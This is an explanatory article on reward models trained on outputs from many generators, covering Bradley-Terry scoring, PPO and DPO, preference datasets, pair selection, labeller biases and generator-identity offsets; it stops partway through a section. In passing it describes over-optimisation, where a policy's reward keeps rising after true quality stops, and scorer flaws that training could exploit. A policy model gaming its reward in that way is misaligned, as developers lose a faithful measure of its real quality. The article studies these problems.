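# Reward models trained on the outputs of many generators, and their use to score new models

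## What a pooled reward model is and what it is used for

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number for how good the output is. Developers usually build one from a language model by adding a small layer that turns the network's final internal state into a score, then training the result on judgements, from people or other AI systems, about which outputs are better. A generator is any model that produces outputs to be judged or scored, such as text, images, video or speech. A pooled reward model is a reward model trained on judgements of outputs from several generators. Developers often use it to score outputs from unseen generators, which contributed nothing to its training data.

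Human judgement remains the standard for quality in most open-ended tasks, but it is slow and expensive to collect, and training needs a lot of it. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a small reinforcement-learning run of 100 steps on a 1.7-billion-parameter model produced 25,600 answers to score. At one minute per answer, scoring them would take one person more than ten working weeks. The model also generates the answers during the run, so nobody can score them in advance.

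Some tasks can be scored without a learned model, by a program that checks a sum against a known answer or runs unit tests on code. Much of the training on mathematics and programming now relies on such checkers, but they need a known answer or a precise specification. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a reward model can also score outputs where a reference answer is missing, expensive or hard to verify.

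### From comparisons to a score

The usual raw material is the preference pair: two outputs for the same prompt, with a label marking the better one. The labeller can be a person, a prompted language model or an existing reward model. To get from pairs to scores, most developers use a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each output a score r and sets the probability that output a beats output b to

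P(a beats b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)),

where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Suppose r(a) is 2.0 and r(b) is 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and sigmoid(1.5) is about 0.82, so a has an 82% chance of winning. Training adjusts the network to minimise, on average over all pairs,

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

This pair's loss is 0.20 if the labeller chose a and 1.70 if the labeller chose b. In the second case, the pair pushes the two scores in the opposite direction, about four and a half times as hard. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the full derivation.

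The formula uses only the difference between scores, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same 82%, and a score of 2.0 means nothing by itself. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) makes this the main contrast between reward models and classifiers that output probabilities. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues, 2026) observes that the arbitrary constant in the scores can even change from one prompt to the next. The constant cancels when two generators answer the same prompts but may not when they answer different ones, in which case their average scores are not strictly comparable. In practice the constants seem less arbitrary than the theory allows. Hasanaliyev and colleagues averaged the scores of 32 sampled responses per prompt, and a simple linear model given only the prompt explained between 46% and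 59% of the variation in those averages, depending on the generator. They speculate that fine-tuning from a pretrained language model favours one common scale.

### Putting the score to work on a policy

The policy is the model that someone trains or selects using the reward model. On-policy data are outputs sampled from the policy during its own training, as opposed to outputs of other models.

In best-of-N sampling, the policy produces N outputs for a prompt and the user keeps the one with the highest score. The policy does not change, but each answer requires the computation of generating N outputs.

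Proximal policy optimization (PPO) does change the policy. This reinforcement-learning algorithm samples outputs, scores them, and shifts the policy in small, capped steps towards outputs that score well. Developers normally add a KL penalty, so that the quantity to maximise becomes

average r(x, y) − β × KL(policy ‖ reference),

where x is the prompt, y the output, and the KL divergence measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the reference, the model it started as. A larger β keeps the policy closer to home.

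Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It rests on the fact that the penalised objective above has an exact solution, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out: the best policy is the reference policy with each output's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled. Solving for r gives

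r(x, y) = β log(policy(y|x) / reference(y|x)) + a term that depends only on x.

The last term cancels within a pair, so the Bradley-Terry loss can be applied to the policy's own probabilities. DPO still needs labelled pairs, which a reward model can supply.

### Why developers pool outputs

Preference data is costly to collect, and different groups have already collected a good deal of it from different generators. In *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained scorers on two existing mixtures, Tulu and Skywork. Skywork helped most with safety and staying on topic, and Tulu helped most with factuality. Combining them gave a higher average score than using either alone for every base model they tried (the base model is the language model that is fine-tuned into a scorer). The comparison doesn't show whether the gain came from a wider set of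 generators or simply from more data.

A second reason to pool generators is that their outputs vary more in quality. A scorer learns little about quality from two equally good outputs, and a single strong generator produces many such pairs. When Malik and colleagues built the safety questions for their benchmark, nearly all recent models correctly refused harmful requests, so the researchers had to use a wide pool of models, including some with deliberately weak safeguards, to get bad answers.

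Many projects also use a public reward model for convenience, instead of training their own. Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, counts reuse across tasks among the advantages of a trained reward model. However, Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, notes that preferences cover matters that depend on the application and the organisation's policies, such as which requests to refuse. A reward model that fits one company's rules may therefore be wrong for another's, even if it was trained on the outputs of many generators.

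Pooled reward models have three main uses:

- ranking whole models, by averaging the scores of each generator's outputs over a shared set of prompts;
- choosing among one model's outputs, as in best-of-N;
- labelling new training pairs, typically by marking the higher-scoring of two outputs as the better one, for DPO or for fitting another reward model.

PPO is a close relative of the last of these, except that it uses the scores directly.

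These uses depend on different parts of the score. Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 to the score of everything a certain generator writes, whatever its quality. This generator offset doesn't affect a choice among that generator's own outputs, since they all carry it, but it does inflate the generator's score in a ranking of whole models. It also distorts labels on cross-generator pairs, whose two outputs come from different generators. Since sigmoid(0.5) is about 0.62, the reward model would give this generator's output a 62% chance of being preferred over an equally good output from a generator with no offset.

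### The precedent in machine translation

Translation researchers had been fitting scorers, which they called evaluation metrics, to the outputs of many systems for years. Older metrics such as BLEU count the word sequences a translation shares with a human reference, and they often agree poorly with human judgement, especially among systems of similar quality. In *BLEURT*, Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020) instead fine-tuned a language model to predict human ratings. The ratings came from WMT, an annual evaluation of competing translation systems, so BLEURT was already a pooled scorer. It used a squared-error loss on ratings, whereas a modern reward model would use preference pairs. On the 2017 data, BLEURT's correlation with human ratings averaged 0.82, compared with 0.48 for sentence-level BLEU.

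Such a metric was meant to score systems that did not exist yet. *Learning to Evaluate Translation Beyond English* (2020) describes fitting the metric to ratings from earlier years of WMT, then entering it in the new year's round. Sellam and colleagues built a stress test for a weakness they called quality drift. As systems improve, a metric trained on ratings from 2015 may fail to separate the best systems of 2019.

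Researchers soon began using learned metrics as rewards. In *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (2021), Shu and colleagues trained translation models to score well on BLEURT. BLEU scores fell on all three major datasets, but when the researchers read 40 sampled translations, they found 25 better than before, 10 about the same and 5 worse. They also found that BLEURT occasionally gave odd scores to translations with rare words, the kind of flaw that further training could exploit.

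Gehrmann argues that reward models and metrics are very similar, but that their researchers have mostly ignored each other. Fewer than 10% of the papers they cited came from the other field. To show the similarity, he tested CometKiwi, a 2022 translation metric with 550 million parameters, on the hard translation pairs of a reward-model benchmark. It picked the better translation from English into Chinese 86% of the time, compared with 80% for the much larger GPT-4o. From Chinese into English, it scored 59% to GPT-4o's 77%. These results are better evidence that metrics and reward models are similar than that metrics are generally superior. Gehrmann recommends that the fields share methods but stay separate, because a measure tends to stop being a good one when it becomes a training target.

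Translation researchers test metrics at two levels. Segment-level tests measure whether a metric orders individual outputs correctly, and system-level tests measure whether it orders whole systems correctly. Gehrmann notes that a metric that does well at one level does not always do well at the other.

### Three kinds of novelty

A deployed reward model often scores material that was not in its training data. The prompts may be new, or the outputs may come from an unseen generator or from a policy that is being trained against the reward model itself. A reward model that is accurate in one of these cases may not be accurate in the others.

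*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment that tested the effects of changing prompts and outputs separately. It took a reward model for English summaries and translated the source texts, the summaries, or both into French, Spanish and German. With everything in English, the model picked the better summary 72.3% of the time. Translating only the source texts lowered this to 70.3%, and translating only the summaries lowered it to 65.7%. Translating the summaries also increased the gap between confidence and accuracy from 14.5 to 20.0 percentage points, while translating the source texts slightly reduced it. Translation is a crude substitute for a new generator, which would normally write in the same language but in a different style. The experiment is therefore evidence that new outputs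 worsen a reward model's performance more than new prompts do, but it is weaker evidence of how much they worsen it.

A policy in training is even harder to score, because its outputs change as it trains. Casper and colleagues, in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), observe that developers usually train the reward model before the policy, which leaves the reward model inaccurate on the kinds of outputs the policy is learning to produce. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this problem statistically. If the reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly, even unlimited data yields only the best approximation for the outputs in that data, and a different approximation would be best once the policy has changed. This argument assumes that the data came from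 the initial policy. A pooled reward model may not have that advantage, since its data can come entirely from other models.

Over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising after true quality has stopped improving, does not always occur. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout the run. However, the run was short, the model was small, and the questions had an answer key. Longer training leaves more room for over-optimisation.

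The clearest evidence that success does not carry over comes from Malik and colleagues. Across 113 reward models, the score on their benchmark had a correlation of 0.87 with results in best-of-16 sampling. They then used 17 reward models for PPO, with the same language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, as the starting policy. Four of the 17 show the pattern:

| Base of the reward model | Preference data | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 average | Average after PPO |
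|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Skywork and Tulu | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork and Tulu | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |

The last two columns average different sets of tasks, so scores are comparable only within a column. The policy scored 54.1 on the PPO tasks before training. The Llama-based reward model was the best of the four at choosing among this policy's outputs but nearly useless for training it. The Tulu-based model in the next row had the same preference data, learning rate and number of passes through the data, which suggests that the base model was the cause. Both base models derive from Llama 3.1 8B, so training went badly even with a fairly closely related base model. The Skywork-only model also did worse in PPO, which Malik and colleagues attribute to unfamiliar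 prompts. But the Tulu data includes outputs of the starting policy, and the lack of those could also explain the drop.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model can rank outputs perfectly and still train a policy very slowly. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but PPO and similar methods also depend on how much the scores differ. Training is slow when the reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the policy is likely to write. Their lower bound on the time needed to reach a given improvement scales with the variance of the scores to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises the minimum time tenfold, all else equal. The variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so the same reward model can work well for one policy and train another very slowly. It is unclear whether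 this explains the Llama-based model's poor results, because Malik and colleagues did not report the variance. For PPO, they recommend copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model and retraining it in one's own setup, instead of using the finished model.

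## Choosing the generators and collecting the comparisons

Malik and colleagues recommend retraining a reward model in one's own setup, which requires preference data. Collecting that data involves choosing the generators, sampling outputs from them, deciding which outputs to compare and finding a labeller. Researchers have tested only some of these choices in controlled experiments, and several well-known pools began with whatever data was already public.

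In *UltraFeedback* (2023), four language models answered each of about 64,000 prompts and GPT-4 scored the answers, a pattern that many later pools followed. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) instead recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers, including groups that matched the census profiles of the UK and the US, to rate answers from 21 models. Many of the prompts concern values or cultural controversies, and each rating links to the rater's profile.

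The Tulu and Skywork mixtures that Malik and colleagues compared date from 2024. GPT-4o labelled the Tulu pairs, while the Skywork team selected its pairs from existing datasets. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) repeated the selection on a much larger scale, gathering 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources and keeping 26 million.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider et al., 2026) reused UltraFeedback's prompts with a new pool of 30 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The largest set of human judgements comes from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a website where visitors enter a prompt, see outputs from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu et al., 2026) trained an image reward model on about 5 million of these votes.

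| Pool | Generators | Comparisons | Labeller | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 4 per prompt | about 64,000 prompts with 4 scored answers each | GPT-4 | 2023 (history) |
| PRISM | 21 | ratings from 1,500 people | people | 2024 (history) |
| Tulu 3 mixture | a wide pool, including the Tulu 3 starting policy | about 270,000 pairs | GPT-4o | 2024 (history) |
| Skywork mixture | those of its source datasets | 80,000 pairs | those of its source datasets | 2024 (history) |
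| Skywork-Reward-V2 | those of more than 40 sources | 40 million pairs, 26 million kept | people for a small core, AI models for the rest | 2025 |
| ActiveUltraFeedback | 30, from 12 families | one pair per prompt, about 60,000 prompts in the main experiment | a prompted language model | 2026 |
| Arena image reward model | over 100 | about 5 million votes | people | April 2025 to June 2026 |

The pools marked as history contain outputs from models that are now more than two years old. They are now used mainly to build newer datasets. Melikidze and colleagues reused UltraFeedback's prompts, and the Skywork-Reward-V2 team started from the older Skywork mixture. A mixture also includes the generators of its sources, so with 40 sources it can be hard to establish which generators are absent from a reward model's training data.

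### Sampling the outputs

A pool needs some bad outputs, and one shortcut is to tell a good model to write badly. Malik and colleagues did this for part of their benchmark, instructing models to slip subtle factual errors into their answers, and compared the results with errors that models had made unprompted. Reward models did worst when all the wrong answers were unprompted. Although this tested finished reward models and not training data, it suggests that deliberately flawed outputs are too easy to detect to stand in for the mistakes generators really make, and that adding weaker or differently trained generators is probably a better way to get variety.

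The number of outputs per prompt also affects labelling. Four outputs give six pairs, so UltraFeedback's prompts could yield about 384,000, although pairs that share an output are not independent evidence. Scoring several outputs together may also make the scores more consistent. For UltraFeedback, GPT-4 gave overall scores to one answer at a time, but scored narrower aspects of quality for all four answers at once. Adding other public data to the training set raised reward-model accuracy by a further 3.1% with the overall scores and 4.2% with the narrower ones. The UltraFeedback paper suggests that seeing the other answers made GPT-4's scoring more consistent. But the narrower scores also came from more specific questions, which could explain the difference just as well.

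### Which generators meet which

Comparing every pair of n generators on one prompt takes n(n−1)/2 judgements. For 30 generators, that is 435 per prompt, or about 26 million over 60,000 prompts. Most projects can manage with far fewer. If each prompt gets a single comparison between two generators chosen at random, 60,000 prompts still provide about 138 comparisons per pair.

A knockout tournament gets more out of each prompt. *T-pro 2.0* (2025), the technical report on a Russian language model, describes one. The n generators answer the same prompt, a language model from outside the tournament judges each match, and winners advance until one is left, which takes n−1 matches. The developers then infer further pairs: if a beats b, and b has already beaten c, they count a as better than c. Each round adds n/2 pairs, direct or inferred, so the total is

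(n/2) × log₂ n.

With eight generators, seven matches give 12 pairs, compared with 28 for the full set. In the final, for example, the winner gains one pair against the losing finalist and one against each of the other three in that finalist's half of the draw.

Inferring pairs assumes that preferences are transitive, but a judge may well prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. The inferred pairs still helped in this case. An 8-billion-parameter reward model scored 0.587 on a Russian translation of RewardBench 2 with them and 0.533 without them. They also made the training set larger, but they needed no extra labelling, so the gain is still useful in practice. The judge also assessed each pair in both orders, and the developers discarded pairs whose verdict depended on the order.

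The comparisons must link all the generators, directly or through intermediaries. Suppose labellers compare A only with B, and C only with D. A leaderboard that fits a Bradley-Terry model with one score per generator then can't determine whether C is better than A, because adding 10 to the scores of both C and D changes none of the predicted probabilities for the pairs that were compared. A reward model will still produce scores for all four, because it scores the outputs themselves and the two groups' outputs have features in common, but no labeller has checked how those scores rank one group against the other.

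The comparisons linking two groups of generators must also include wins for each group. If one group wins all of them, the best-fitting gap between the groups is infinite. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulation of 2,000 votes among seven models whose true strengths were set in advance. The Bradley-Terry fit recovered the correct order when every model was compared with every other, but it put four of the seven in the wrong place when only some pairs could be compared.

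### Wide and narrow gaps in quality

T-pro's developers paired models of similar size because they expected a large model to beat a small one nearly always, and thought the reward model would learn little from such obvious cases. Experiments by Melikidze and colleagues seem to contradict this. They kept the prompts and the 30 generators fixed and changed only the rule for choosing a pair. They trained the same base model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, on each resulting dataset, once as a reward model and once as a policy with DPO.

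Several of the rules rely on running estimates of quality. A group of small networks predicts a score for each output. The mean of their predictions is the estimate, and the standard deviation (sd) measures how uncertain it is. A rule called DeltaUCB picks the outputs a and b that maximise

sigmoid((mean(a) + β × sd(a)) − (mean(b) − β × sd(b))),

where β sets how much weight uncertainty gets. This is the pair with the widest gap that the estimates leave plausible. Another rule, double reverse Thompson sampling (DRTS), adds an element of chance. It draws two random sets of plausible scores, then takes the highest-scoring output from one set and the lowest from the other.

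| How the pair is chosen | Outputs to label per prompt | Reward model's gain | DPO policy's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 0.339 | 0.120 |
| Best and worst of all 30, according to the judge | 30 | 0.318 | 0.111 |
| DRTS | 2 | 0.312 | 0.127 |
| The most uncertain pair | 2 | 0.297 | 0.016 |
| Best of 4 random outputs, with one of the other 3 | 4 | 0.287 | 0.036 |
| Two at random | 2 | 0.278 | 0.046 |
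| Two that are both likely to be good | 2 | 0.224 | 0.023 |
| Qwen 3 32B always preferred to Qwen 3 0.6B | 0 | 0.100 | 0.137 |

The gains are over the untrained base model, on a scale from 0 to 1. The reward-model column uses RewardBench 2, and the policy column averages four other benchmarks. Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.02 in the reward-model column and below 0.008 in the policy column as noise.

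Selecting pairs with wide gaps in quality gave the best reward models, and pairing two good answers did worse than pairing at random. Random pairing did fairly well for reward models, and the researchers take this as a sign that diversity matters more for them than the size of the gap. Reward models also needed more data than DPO policies. With DRTS or DeltaUCB, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs trained a better DPO policy than 60,000 random pairs did, but a reward model needed about 40,000 to match training on the full dataset without active selection.

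The fixed Qwen pairing needs no labeller and has a wide gap between its two models. It produced the best average for DPO policies, largely because of one benchmark, but was by far the worst data for training reward models. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity. It may also be that, because the larger model always wins, a reward model can fit the data by recognising that model's style, without learning much about quality that carries over to other generators.

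If this is right, T-pro's practice is compatible with these results. Matching models by size keeps size from predicting which response is preferred, and choosing a wide gap separately for each prompt lets different generators win on different prompts. The damage would then come from a gap that coincides with the generator's identity, but confirming this would take a direct test.

The table leaves out the computation that active selection requires. All 30 generators must answer every prompt before the rule can choose two outputs, which means 1.8 million outputs for 60,000 prompts. Active selection therefore saves labelling but not computation, and makes most sense when the labellers are expensive, whereas the labeller in these experiments was a language model.

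### Same-generator pairs and the policy's own outputs

When both answers in a pair come from the same generator, the reward model cannot use the generator's identity as a clue to which is better. Malik and colleagues used such pairs in the part of their benchmark that tests precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u. A strong model's answer that breaks such a rule may be better overall than a weak model's answer that follows it. Taking all the answers to a prompt from one model keeps their general quality roughly equal. For factual questions, the researchers tried both same-model and mixed sets of answers and found no clear difference in difficulty, perhaps because a factual error decides which answer is worse, whichever model made it.

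However, a strong generator's outputs may all be good. Malik and colleagues originally considered stronger models for their best-of-16 experiment, but so many of the 16 answers were correct that choosing among them revealed little about the reward models. Same-generator pairs also don't directly show how one generator compares with another. A reward model trained only on them would have to extrapolate to rank whole models, so a pool meant for ranking also needs cross-generator pairs.

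Developers who already know which policy they will train can include its outputs in the pool. There is a hint of the benefit in Malik and colleagues' PPO experiment, whose policy supplied some of the Tulu mixture. Among reward models built on Tulu models, the nine well-trained ones whose data included the Tulu mixture gave the policy an average score between 59.5 and 60.7 after PPO, while the two trained only on Skywork data gave it 58.5 at most. The Skywork-only models also did worse than eight of those nine in best-of-16 sampling from the same policy, even though they beat seven of the nine on the benchmark. Training on the policy's outputs may have helped the reward models, but the Tulu mixture is also more than three times as large as the Skywork data.

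A reward model can also favour generators that are familiar from its training data. Reward models trained on Tulu data ranked the outputs of Tulu models higher than reward models trained on Skywork data did. This matters little if the reward model is only used to train a Tulu policy, but it matters a good deal if it is used to rank Tulu against its competitors.

### People and AI models as labellers

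AI labels are cheap, but they reflect the judge's preferences. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) compared datasets with different labellers. In votes by Arena visitors, preferred answers averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160. When GPT-4 judged answers for the AlpacaEval benchmark, the averages were 325 and 239. People and GPT-4 both favoured bold text, lists and exclamation marks, though GPT-4's preference was usually stronger. GPT-4 also favoured emojis and links. The datasets had different prompts and generators, which may explain some of the difference. In a more controlled test, GPT-4 Turbo judged pairs of answers that were identical except for one feature. It chose the version with bold text 89.5% of the time and the version with emojis 86.75% of the time.

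The form of the question affects how much longer the preferred answers are. In UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 scored separate aspects of quality, preferred answers averaged 198 words and rejected ones 175, a smaller relative gap than in the human votes. The choice of judge also affects what the reward model does well. T-pro's developers trained otherwise similar reward models on labels from two language models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B-A22B. Training on the DeepSeek labels gave a score of 0.756 for recognising on-topic answers, against 0.324 with the Qwen labels, but the Qwen labels gave a better score on mathematics, 0.688 against 0.598. The developers noticed that Qwen consistently preferred longer answers.

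A small amount of skewed data can bias a reward model. Zhang and colleagues removed all pairs containing lists from a filtered version of UltraFeedback, then added pairs in which an answer with a list beat the same answer without one. Adding 0.7%, or about 500 pairs at most, raised the reward model's preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%. The same share of pairs favouring bold text raised its preference for bold text from 57.5% to 88%. Each pair had an unusually strong effect because its two answers differed only in formatting. In an ordinary pool, pairs from a generator that often wins and often uses lists would each have a weaker effect, but there would probably be many more than 500 of them.

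Skywork-Reward-V2 compared several ways of checking the labels on a sample of public pairs before training on them. Checking by language models raised the average benchmark score by only 0.1 points over the starting reward model, compared with 2.3 points for checking by people. Showing the language models similar pairs that people had already labelled added 0.9 points to their gain.

A second experiment tested what made the human labels useful. When annotators had only the conversation and the two answers, the gain was 0.4 points, less than the differences of up to 0.6 points that the team had already found between its data samples. AI-written notes on the task and on what a good answer needed raised the gain to 1.1. With the full procedure, which included search engines, AI assistants and running code, it reached 3.2. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from careful checking with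 good tools, and less from the annotator being human. Both experiments covered only the first of eight rounds of collection, so later ones may have worked differently.

For the full dataset, language models guided by human examples extended the labelled core to about a million pairs, and automatic checks handled the remaining tens of millions. The quality of the pairs mattered more than their number. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the starting reward model. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on about 290,000 checked pairs beat the best earlier open one, which had 70 billion parameters.

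Collecting more votes still helps when the labels are reasonably good. Ban and colleagues removed careless voters and poor prompts from the Arena data, then trained image policies with the help of reward models fitted to different numbers of votes. With 10,000 votes, the trained policy's images beat those of its starting model 53.7% of the time. This rose to 60.7% with 100,000 votes, 61.1% with 500,000 and 64.2% with the full set of about 5.6 million pairs. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small rise between 100,000 and 500,000 votes is weak evidence of improvement. Votes capture an image's overall appeal better than whether it contains every object the prompt asked for, and when the researchers trained a policy only on the reward learned from votes, its images eventually got worse.

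### Combining existing pools

Many teams can't collect new judgements on this scale and combine public datasets instead. With the Tulu and Skywork mixtures, the size of the gain depended on the base model. These are Malik and colleagues' RewardBench 2 averages, with the best result from several training settings in each case:

| Base model | Tulu only | Skywork only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 63.5 | 66.7 | 68.2 |
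| Tulu 3 8B DPO | 62.0 | 66.0 | 68.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B RL | 62.5 | 65.2 | 68.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 63.7 | 64.5 | 73.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 | 70.5 | 72.8 |
| Tulu 3 70B SFT | 66.2 | not reported | 72.2 |

Where results exist for both single mixtures and their combination, the combination beats the better single mixture by 8.8 points for Qwen and by 1.5 to 3.5 points for the others. About 60% of the Qwen gain comes from one of the benchmark's six parts, which tests whether a reward model treats several correct answers as roughly equal. The other gains are a better guide to what to expect.

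Combining the Tulu and Skywork data mostly preserves the strengths of each mixture. With Tulu 3 8B SFT as the base, the reward model scored 74.3 on factuality when trained on Tulu data, 62.9 on Skywork data and 73.3 on both. For staying on topic, the scores were 71.3, 93.7 and 88.9. But in mathematics the combination scored 57.9, below either mixture alone.

Size accounts for part of the gain, since using only a sample of the two mixtures made the results worse. But size can't explain all of it, because the 80,000 Skywork pairs gave better results than the 270,000 Tulu pairs for every base model with results for both. New generators, new prompts and different labellers may all have contributed.

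### When some generators appear far more often than others

Even in a pool of a hundred generators, most comparisons may involve only a few of them. The training loss is an average over pairs, so a generator that appears in ten times as many pairs has roughly ten times as much influence on it. Arena is the best-documented case of this imbalance. Singh and colleagues examined about 2 million of its text votes, covering 243 models from 42 providers, mainly between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of these researchers work at Cohere, which submits models to Arena, and they disclose this.

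The most frequently shown models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while the highest rate for Reka, a small company, was 3.3%. Overall, OpenAI's models accounted for an estimated 20.4% of the data and Google's for 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together accounted for 29.7%. Singh and colleagues were studying the leaderboard and did not train reward models on these votes, but a reward model fitted to the votes without correction would be trained on many more examples of OpenAI's and Google's styles than of most others.

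Private testing adds to the imbalance. Meta tested 27 unreleased variants on Arena before releasing Llama 4. Variants of one model are probably similar, so they add less variety than the same number of unrelated models would. Arena also removes private comparisons from the datasets it publishes, so outside teams using public data get a different pool from the one Arena collected.

Models leave the pool unevenly as well. Arena had cut the sampling of 205 of the 243 models to nearly zero, although its code listed only 47 as retired. Meanwhile the prompts changed; the share in Russian, for example, grew from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. Older models were therefore compared mostly on older kinds of prompts. Singh and colleagues simulated this with four models and two kinds of task, and found that removing one model halfway through, as the tasks shifted, changed the final ranking.

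Access to the data can also change the generators. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a 7-billion-parameter model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate against Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on Arena-style prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. A provider that receives more votes and prompts can fit its next model more closely to Arena's users, and that model's outputs then enter the pool.

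Developers can reduce the imbalance after collection by capping the number of pairs per generator or giving rare generators more weight. Capping discards labels, though, and extra weight magnifies the errors in a small sample. It is better to sample evenly from the start. Arena's own researchers once proposed choosing the next pairing with probability proportional to

√(v/n) − √(v/(n+1)),

where n is the number of votes the pairing already has and v is the estimated variance of its win rate. The expression measures how much one more vote would reduce the uncertainty. If two pairings have the same variance, one with 100 votes is about 31 times as likely to come up next as one with 1,000. Singh and colleagues found no evidence that Arena was using the rule.

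## Fitting one score to many generators

Most developers train the reward model on all the comparisons with the same Bradley-Terry loss. The model receives a prompt and an output but not the generator's name, though the text usually reveals it. *Style over Substance* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied short descriptions of people's emotions in video clips, written by seven AI models. A simple classifier based on word frequencies identified the right generator 99.5% of the time, compared with 14.3% for guessing. A reward model can process text far better than that classifier, so it can use the same clues.

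### The generator offset

The effect is easiest to follow if the learned score has two parts:

s(x, y) = q(x, y) + b_g,

where q is the network's estimate of the quality of output y for prompt x, and b_g is the offset of the generator g that wrote it. For two outputs y and y′, from generators g and h, the loss depends only on the difference

s(x, y) − s(x, y′) = q(x, y) − q(x, y′) + (b_g − b_h).

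The bracketed term is zero when both outputs in a pair come from the same generator, so such pairs provide no training signal for the offset. In pairs from different generators, the term remains and shifts the predicted probability.

Treating each generator as having one fixed offset is a simplification. The network computes the offset from vocabulary, length, layout and tone, so an output that departs from its generator's usual style will get less of that generator's offset. The offset may also be larger on some kinds of prompt than on others. Working out how much of a generator's high average is quality and how much is offset takes evidence beyond the scores, such as new human judgements.

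Raw scores for different prompts remain hard to compare, because adding a constant c(x) to every score for prompt x leaves the loss unchanged. Some developers add a small penalty that pulls scores towards zero, as in *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026). This makes the constants less arbitrary, but scores would then be centred near zero both for a prompt that every generator answers well and for one that every generator answers badly.

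### Why training rewards the offset

Suppose b_g rises slightly, and let P be the predicted probability that g's output wins a given cross-generator pair. If g's output did win, the loss falls at a rate of 1 − P. If it lost, the loss rises at a rate of P. Over all the cross-generator pairs that include g, these effects balance when

sum of P = number of pairs that g won.

Training therefore moves the offset until the predicted wins match the actual wins. The offset makes up the average shortfall when q misses something that people respond to, and it would be unnecessary if q captured everything they respond to.

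In the extreme case, q captures nothing. Suppose generator A beats generator B in 75% of their pairs. The best a scorer can do without using the content is to set A's offset above B's by ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1. This lowers the average loss on these pairs from 0.69 to 0.56. The inference is reasonable within the pool, because A's outputs win more often and so knowing which generator produced an output is evidence about its quality.

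It can also produce respectable test results. If 80% of the pairs are cross-generator and identity alone predicts 75% of those correctly, a scorer that ignores content gets

0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 70%

of all pairs right. A held-out sample of the same pool would not expose the problem, because the same generators win there too.

Yang and colleagues found something close to this in practice. Human judges had compared the emotion descriptions and picked the more accurate one, and every pair contrasted two different generators. The generators' win rates ranged from 32% to 79%. The researchers predicted the judges' choices with a logistic regression that received only the names of the two generators, and compared it with fine-tuned judges of 7 billion parameters. They then looked separately at the 552 of 1,625 pairs in which the generator with the lower win rate had won. The scores below are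 weighted F1, which stays close to accuracy here:

| What makes the prediction | All pairs | Pairs won by the usually weaker generator |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the two descriptions | 56.1 | 18.8 |
| Names of the two generators | 65.5 | 6.5 |
| Fine-tuned judge, text only | 66.5 | 20.4 |
| Fine-tuned judge, text, video and sound | 66.8 | 27.5 |

The large judges barely beat the name-based prediction, and the judge with the video did no better than the one without it. On the pairs in the last column, the judges scored below chance, which is about 50, so they tended to favour the usual winner even when people had preferred the other description. Shuffling the names lowered the name-based prediction's score to 47.3, which confirms that it depended on the generators' identities.

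Each of these labels comes from a single annotator, and the task is narrow. But the pattern also appears outside emotion descriptions. *IsoVRBench* (2026) reports that generator identity alone predicts 74.1% to 78.2% of the human labels in benchmarks for video reward models.

### A new generator inherits someone else's offset

When a generator is not in the training pool, the reward model adjusts the scores of its outputs by whatever offset it has learned for their style. A strong new model that writes like a weak older one will therefore be scored too low.

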